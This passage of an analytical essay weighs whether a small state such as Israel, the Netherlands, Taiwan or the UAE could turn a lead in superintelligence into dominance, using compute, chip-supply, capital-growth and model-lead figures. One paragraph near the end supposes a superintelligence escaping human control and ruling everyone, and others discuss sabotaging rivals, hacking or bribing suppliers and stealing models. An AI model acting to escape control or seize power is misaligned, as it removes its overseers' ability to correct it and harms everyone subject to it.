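In the second version, Israel earns almost unlimited income from new medicines, software, films and consulting, and spends it on minerals and other materials. It converts its factories to make cheap, capable robots. Within months it is about to cover its desert with fusion reactors and mines, while the United States is still converting its first factories. Kokotajlo accepted that Israel would eventually have to turn its wealth into territory or resources in space, or other countries would catch up.

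Davidson mainly replied that the leader would need help from existing companies. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any machines it built with Israeli AI, or wait six months and work with the Americans. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or outbid it for its suppliers' parts. Davidson doubted this because ASML already keeps secrets on computers with no internet connection and in its employees' heads. It also built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so even a very capable newcomer would need many months to replace it.

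He also asked why the winner would be Israel. An Israeli AI company free to trade would do most of its business with foreigners, and much of the resulting production would happen in countries that could tax it. Kokotajlo answered that he had imagined the company and the government working closely together, though he thought the company might outgrow the rest of the world by itself.

Davidson considered sabotage Kokotajlo's best argument. If the leader could keep everyone else from building superintelligence for years, ASML would have no other customer to wait for. But Israel would then be sabotaging several nuclear powers, and one of Kokotajlo's conditions was that those powers not attack Israel or cut off its trade.

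### How fast would factories have to multiply?

The scenario also depends on how quickly a small state could build physical capital (factories, machines, buildings and roads). Suppose it owns 0.5 per cent of the world's physical capital and everyone else's stays the same. The others own 199 times as much, so the state's capital would have to double about 7.6 times (log₂ 199) to match theirs.

| Time for one doubling | Time to match the rest of the world | Share of world capital after six months |
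|---|---|---|
| 24 days | 6 months | 50% |
| 1 month | 8 months | 24% |
| 3 months | 23 months | 2% |
| 1 year | 8 years | 0.7% |

The state would have to double its capital about every 24 days to match the world within a six-month lead, even if other countries built nothing. If it doubled its capital every month while other countries doubled theirs every two months, it would need about 15 months to catch up. If they grew as fast as it did, it would never catch up.

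Davidson made a similar calculation for a single company. If the company started with 1 trillion dollars of physical capital and the rest of the world had about 400 trillion, its capital would have to double nine times to overtake the world's, or once a month to do so in nine months. He estimated that soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double.

He later decided this was too pessimistic, because the company would have more capable AI by the end of an intelligence explosion than at the start, and more time to experiment with robots. After the discussion with Kokotajlo, he thought the most plausible route for a company involved a lead of about six months, about $250 billion of capital and robots that doubled in number every month or faster, though he would still have bet against it.

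Kokotajlo was more optimistic about speed. He put the chance that superintelligent AI systems could design and build tiny self-copying machines within three months at between 5 and 50 per cent. Davidson agreed that it was above 5 per cent. No factory has ever come close to copying itself in a month, so neither man had much experience on which to base his estimate.

### Leads and lags in 2026

Leads among AI developers are easier to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives scores for strong models from seven developers in early 2026.

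| Developer | Country | Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 159 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 157 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 156 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | April | 155 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April | 152 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max | April | 150 |
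| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | April | 150 |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the top four means little. The lead also changes often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year until February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

National leads last longer. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The United States has therefore already had about as long a lead over China as Kokotajlo gave Israel over the United States, without gaining control over China. Kokotajlo would not expect it to have gained control, because at today's pace a six-month lead amounts to only six months of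 progress.

Open-weight models are a good measure of diffusion, because their developers publish the trained system and anyone with enough computers can run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best of them have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. The lag can be longer on less familiar tasks. In a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind.

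These figures may make copying look easier than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private tests and found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month figure, the true lag would be close to eight months.

Developers have sometimes copied an important advance quickly. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. But in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering, and only four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. It was the first highly capable open model of this kind, although it did not fully catch up. Davidson thinks OpenAI made the method much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that results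 improved when the model used more computation per answer. The American account of the Manhattan Project helped Soviet physicists in a similar way.

Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic investor pitch predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would later be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up." That had not happened by spring 2026, when four American companies were within about four points of one another. But the gaps could widen if AI comes to do much of the research, which the prediction depends on.

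### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Rendall and colleagues think an intelligence explosion has arguably begun, because AI engineers now rely heavily on AI systems that write code. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey is weak evidence that an explosion has already begun, because the experts were predicting what would happen after AI reached that level.

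If AI were greatly accelerating its own development, scores on the capabilities index should be rising faster and faster. By Epoch AI's figures, they rose by about 8 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The rate was about 18 points a year from then until GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 13 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Progress sped up after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these scores show no further acceleration after GPT-5.

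The index could miss some of the effect. Nobody knows whether a one-point gain at 155 represents as much progress as one at 130, and AI systems may be doing more of the work while the remaining problems get harder. The index also mostly compares released models, so it would not reflect a lead that a company kept to itself. Still, the scores show nothing close to the hundredfold acceleration in Kokotajlo's scenario.

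### General-purpose technology

In his 2020 essay *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expected AI to spread too widely for any country to monopolise it. He reasoned that AI is a general-purpose technology, that companies and universities do most of the research, and that inventions based on commercial research tend to spread faster than purely military ones such as stealth. A competitor can also learn a lot just from knowing that someone else's algorithm works. The short lags of 2026 fit this forecast well.

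He also expected cheaper computing to remove a barrier to copying, which has turned out to be only partly true. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds a year, while the amount used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year. These trends make it easier for a small state to copy last year's AI but much harder for it to build the most capable systems.

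Horowitz made two exceptions. Specialised military systems, such as software that helps a commander manage a complex battle, have few civilian equivalents, so their inventors might keep a larger advantage. The more important exception was AGI, an algorithm able to write other algorithms and work in many fields, which he thought would give the first country to have it a substantial advantage. His essay is therefore evidence against a monopoly on the AI of its time, but it leaves open whether superintelligence would be different.

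Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI note that general-purpose advances and long-run shifts in economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Britain's industrial lead fits this pattern. This suggests that a small state would probably need AI to transform its whole economy, not just to provide a new weapon.

### The dispute over wonder weapons

Weisiger doubts that even AGI would produce what he calls "wonder-weapons", such as a cyberattack that disarms an enemy completely or sensors that reveal everything on a battlefield. He considers the possible gains from AGI making better decisions separately from the possible gains from it making faster ones.

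Weisiger argues that a perfect general would still lose fairly often, because capable opponents avoid being predictable. Germany defeated France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If the Allies had recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might have identified this plan as Germany's best gamble, but it would still have been a gamble. Against a well-prepared defence, an AGI could at most find the route through with the fewest losses, and those losses would still be heavy. Weisiger adds that today's AI sometimes makes surprisingly basic mistakes, and that enemies would look for similar weaknesses in a military AGI.

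He thinks superior intelligence would help most in cyberwar, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, because it would have no reliable way into computers without a network connection. But Stuxnet reached such computers at Natanz, probably on a memory stick that somebody carried in.

Speed would bring advantages, for example in controlling swarms of drones. But in a war between equals, an army would lose those drones quickly, so its success would depend on how fast its factories could replace them. Weisiger also expects AI well short of AGI to give armed forces many of the benefits of speed, so the first state with AGI would have a smaller advantage over other advanced armies. He accepts that the gap between armies that use AI well and those that do not would grow.

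Weisiger's argument works best if AGI mainly helps armies use existing kinds of weapons. Kokotajlo instead has in mind AI that invents weapons decades ahead of anyone else's. Even with excellent generals, the French army of 1940 could not have stopped the aircraft and missiles of 1990. Weisiger admits that nobody can say in advance what a wonder weapon would look like, so past countermeasures do not prove that rivals would counter it in time.

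Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks rivals could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He and other sceptics also note that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which takes time. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, expects robot factories to remove much of that delay and produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The disagreement is therefore largely about manufacturing, where a small state starts far behind.

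Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, rejects the premise. He puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, if AGI means one system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking. He argues that machines can observe and shoot, but people must still decide what matters and what is worth fighting for. He also warns that AI companies and arms makers profit from frightening predictions. This is a good reason to check the predictions, but it does not show that they are false. A small state also would not need a machine that exceeded people at everything. Its government could choose the aims, and AI that was excellent only at research and engineering might be enough to achieve them.

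AI might spread power more widely instead of concentrating it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, asks whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive abilities. If many states and groups gained new ways to do terrible damage, a small state could deter attacks more easily but would find it much harder to rule others.

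### How a lead could still become decisive

The short lags of 2026 arose while the leading companies were selling access to their best models and announcing their results. Rivals can pay for access to a model and train their own on its output, and they can learn from what the developer publishes. A government that took over the leading company could stop both the sales and the publications. Rivals would then have to rely on their own research and on theft, and the gap could grow well beyond seven months even without an intelligence explosion. But the government would have to give up most of the company's income, which a small state could afford to do for less time than a large one.

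Even a seven-month lead could become decisive if AI greatly sped up the leader's research and factories before it did much for anyone else's.

AI could also help with occupation, which has always required more people than small states have. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, suggests that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government unshakable. If machines could watch and patrol every street, a small state could control large countries with far fewer soldiers and police. Weisiger expects AI to make a conquered people harder to govern, because they would dismiss even honest messages as enemy propaganda and resist more fiercely. But his objection concerns persuasion, and a conqueror with enough machines might rely on force alone.

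All these routes to dominance assume that the state could control its own superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the central assumption of the dominance doctrine. Many AI researchers doubt that anyone yet knows how to do this. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might rule everyone, including the state that built it. A small state trying to stay six months ahead of much larger rivals would be under great pressure to skip the tests that might reveal this danger.

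## Does any small state have the means to lead in AI?

Kokotajlo's scenario starts with Israel already having a superintelligence. A real small state would have to build one or get hold of someone else's, and building one takes chips, data centres, electricity, researchers and a lot of money. A few small states have plenty of one of these, but none is close to having enough of all five.

### Chips, electricity and money

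In March 2025 the leading AI data centre was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Tennessee. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it had 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost 7 billion dollars, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. The cost and power needs of leading sites had both been doubling every year. On that trend, a leading site at the end of 2026 would cost about 24 billion dollars and need about a gigawatt. Epoch AI, which compiled the data, projects a 9-gigawatt site in 2030 at a cost of hundreds of billions. Singapore's power stations produce about 6.5 gigawatts on average, so the 2030 site would use more electricity than the whole country does now.

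By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's total in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, requiring over 10 gigawatts of power.

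The distribution by country is just as uneven. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the capacity of large AI clusters was in the United States, 15 per cent was in China, and about a tenth was in all other countries. Epoch AI thought this distribution was broadly representative, but the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and have since been retired. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that as of August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all the computation used to train the most advanced ones.

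Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest a combined 720 to 740 billion dollars in 2026, according to a calculation from their latest guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of this pays for chips and data centres, but some goes to other investments, such as Amazon's warehouses. The table compares this total with rounded figures for the output of four small, rich states.

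| State | Population | Annual output | The four firms' investment relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6 million | $600 billion | 1.2 times |
| Israel | 10 million | $600 billion | 1.2 times |
| United Arab Emirates | 11 million | $550 billion | 1.3 times |
| Netherlands | 18 million | $1,300 billion | 0.6 times |

If Israel spent 5 per cent of its economic output on computers, it would have 30 billion dollars a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, now invests that much in under eight weeks. The money would buy one leading site in 2026, but if the cost trend continues, a single site would cost more than 90 billion dollars by the end of 2028. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that even the American firms can no longer pay for all their spending themselves, and that Alphabet plans to raise 85 billion dollars from investors and Meta 95 billion.

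A state with large savings could spend more for a while. Norway's two trillion dollars of foreign investments would cover the four firms' spending for almost three years.

Small states' strongest resource for AI is their researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head. Singapore would need 57 times as many per head as the United States to match the American total, but a single project needs far fewer people than that. The paper on DeepSeek's R1 lists about 200 authors. Singapore or Israel could assemble a team of that size but might struggle to give it enough computers.

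### The Dutch monopoly on lithography

A small state might not need its own giant data centres if it controlled something that everyone else's data centres depended on. The Netherlands comes close because of ASML, whose lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and can print finer lines than its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more. Manufacturers of the best AI chips rely on EUV machines, and ASML is the only supplier, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

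If the Dutch government stopped ASML's deliveries of chipmaking machines to the United States to get its way in a dispute, American chip factories would keep using the machines they had, though they would eventually run short of ASML's spare parts and engineers. The United States could retaliate before then, because the light source in every EUV machine comes from a San Diego business that ASML bought in 2013. The German company Zeiss makes the lenses and mirrors, so Germany would also have a say. ASML would lose some of its few large customers, and the Netherlands would be quarrelling with the country it most relies on for its defence.

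In practice, the pressure has come from the United States. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China at American urging (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). In 2023 it also restricted exports of some DUV machines. Dutch ministers shared some of the American worries about China, so pressure was probably not their only reason.

At the end of November 2026, the US Congress was negotiating a much stricter law, the MATCH Act. According to UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*, the act would give allies 150 days to align their rules on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China with American ones. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. About a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from China.

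The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). But if the US bill to curb ASML's sales passed, he planned to ask Washington not to enforce it. Boursorama's *Les Pays-Bas demanderont à Washington de ne pas appliquer la loi MATCH* cites the trade researcher Sanne van der Lugt, who thinks Europe could ignore the law only if it were ready for a full-scale trade conflict with the United States. The Dutch therefore needed the rest of Europe's help to decide for themselves where ASML could sell its machines.

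The monopoly may not last, either. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that tighter restrictions could speed up China's development of a competing technology. By the end of 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips with it.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan has 23 million people and governs itself, although China claims it and few countries recognise it as a state. Stanford HAI reports that almost all the computing power behind notable AI models comes from chips made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. If TSMC stopped deliveries, the supply of new AI chips would run out within months, so a Taiwanese embargo would hurt much sooner than a Dutch one.

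TSMC needs ASML's machines and American design software, and most of its revenue comes from American customers. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy by sea. It buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help if China invades, so using its chips against American interests would put its own defense at risk. In 2020 a new American export rule forced TSMC to stop producing chips for the Chinese company Huawei, then its second-largest customer. In 2025, with President Trump threatening tariffs on imported chips, TSMC raised its planned investment in American factories to 165 billion dollars, and each factory that opens there reduces Taiwan's leverage.

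Taiwan has tried to use its chip exports to change another government's policy. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it to leave the capital, and in September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa. It suspended them two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. The dispute concerned the status of one office, and South Africa was in no position to harm Taiwan.

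The Dutch and Taiwanese monopolies have together held back a great power, China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. But the United States chose the target and set the terms. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan could have organised such an embargo alone, because it works only if all the main suppliers take part.

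### Data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) makes no advanced chips, but it has energy, land and money to offer companies that use such chips. In May 2025 it began work with American partners on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt site costing $30 billion.

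The United States attached conditions to the chips. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In July 2026, a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), relaxed the terms. Emirati government agencies and approved companies can now get advanced chips without a licence, while everyone else in the UAE still needs one. But two Emirati AI companies on the approved list must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on it.

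EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) identifies the two companies as the Emirati firms G42 and Core42, and says that the rule does not specify what becoming American involves. Saudi Arabia has less secure access, under a licence that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user. The American government issued the Emirati rule without public consultation and could presumably withdraw it just as quickly.

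American controls also cover what a host does with its chips. Since November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world has needed an American licence to supply large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. Trump has also threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, but The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies* reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials about the tax.

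Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute is more optimistic. He told EnterpriseAM that open models, abundant energy and careful investment will give the Gulf growing autonomy, and that American companies are now too committed to the region for Washington to reverse course easily. He may be right that the Gulf states will gain bargaining power. But a state that aims to lead in AI must keep getting the newest chips, and an American company designs almost all of those it buys.

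The war with Iran showed that data centres in the UAE are vulnerable to attack, which is a more basic weakness. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres there, and six months later Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of its zones in the country. Emirati officials are now considering spreading the planned campus across the country and putting part of it underground.

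In a crisis, the Emirati government could try to seize Stargate UAE. The site's one gigawatt would equal nearly a tenth of the world's AI capacity as of January 2026, a much larger share than a state of 11 million people could otherwise expect. But the American tenants could delete their models or lock the government out. The government would get no replacement chips, and American forces are stationed nearby at Al Dhafra Air Base.

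### A discovery that needs less compute

These obstacles would matter less if superintelligence turned out to need few chips. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that today's methods are very wasteful. The computation needed for a given result is already falling by about two-thirds a year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. A small team could make a large part of the next advance. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia chips and put the cost of the final run at under $6 million, though that excludes earlier research and experiments.

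Investors take the possibility seriously. Safe Superintelligence, a company with offices in California and Tel Aviv, had raised about 3 billion dollars by April 2025 without releasing a product. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has argued that progress now depends more on new ideas than on larger computers.

The benefit of such an idea depends on how many chips its owner has. If the United States still had three-quarters of the world's AI compute in January 2026, a fiftieth of the American total would have been about 225,000 H100 equivalents. Israel or Singapore could afford that many. Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by how much each one achieves with the methods available. The table shows how the small state's effective compute would compare with its rival's if the small state discovered a more efficient method.

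| Gain from the discovery | Equivalent in ordinary efficiency progress | Small state's effective compute while the method is secret | After the rival learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | A fifth of its rival's | A fiftieth |
| 50 times | 3.6 years | Equal | A fiftieth |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | Twice its rival's | A fiftieth |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 20 times its rival's | A fiftieth |

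Just to catch up, the small state would need a discovery worth more than three years of the whole industry's progress. But with full use of a gigawatt site like Stargate UAE, it would have a little over an eighth of America's compute at the time, so a tenfold gain from a secret method would put it ahead. Combining Gulf computers with a secret method is therefore a more plausible way to lead than relying on either alone, but American companies run the computers.

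The lead would probably last months, or perhaps a year or two if the state published and sold nothing. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning method in four months, but OpenAI had publicized it. A government could guard a method more closely if only 200 people knew it, though thousands of researchers in larger countries would be looking for the same thing and might find it independently. A rival could also catch up without learning the method, by using more compute. If the rival's compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the pace of the largest training runs, and the small state could get no more chips, a twofold lead would disappear in less than six months.

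A larger state could do far more with the same discovery. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, so the American government could move many existing chips to the new method without building anything. China could use it too, and so could every other small state with a few thousand chips. The discoverer would need to turn its lead into a lasting advantage before other states adopted the method. In practice, the intelligence explosion would have to be very fast and start before the secret got out.

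### Stealing a model

A small state could avoid the cost of training a model by stealing one. In late February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone leaked it online for anyone to download. Israel, for example, has some of the world's best hackers, as Stuxnet suggests. But no government is publicly known to have stolen a leading company's best model, and the companies have more reason to guard their models now than Meta did then.

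A small state that stole a leading model would at best match the owner, who would still have the model and would probably be training the next one. With a fiftieth of the owner's chips, it could run only a fiftieth as many copies. The stolen model would also soon be out of date, since the median leading model has held first place for about seven weeks. A larger state could steal the same model and run more copies, so China would gain more from theft than Israel would.

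A state that stole the model might get ahead by then crippling the owner's computers. But it would also have to sabotage at least three other American companies at about the same time, because their models are almost as good.

### Acquiring a leading company

Abu Dhabi already owns part of Anthropic, a leading AI company. EnterpriseAM reports that the emirate's AI investment fund, MGX, helped lead a 30-billion-dollar investment in the company in February 2026. But no Gulf investor owns as much as 5 per cent of Anthropic, the share that would require disclosure in its listing documents. Investors expected the company to be worth 1.5 to 1.75 trillion dollars when it listed, so half of it would cost at least 750 billion dollars, more than the UAE produces in a year. The American government can also block foreign purchases on security grounds.

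Companies in large states have more often bought companies in small states than the reverse. Mellanox, an Israeli company, made equipment that links thousands of chips into a single AI cluster, and Nvidia bought it in 2020 for about $7 billion. Israel kept the engineers and the taxes they pay, but an American company now decides who gets the products.

A company might also choose to move, perhaps to escape regulation or a government takeover. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, the Chinese government opened a review of the sale, so the move had not put Manus beyond China's reach.

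The same would apply to an American company on a larger scale. It could take its model files and some of its staff to Singapore, but most of its chips would still be in the United States, often in data centres that belong to other firms. If the American government cut off its access to those chips, the company would have only its current model and whatever computers Singapore could supply, and its competitors could overtake it within weeks or months.
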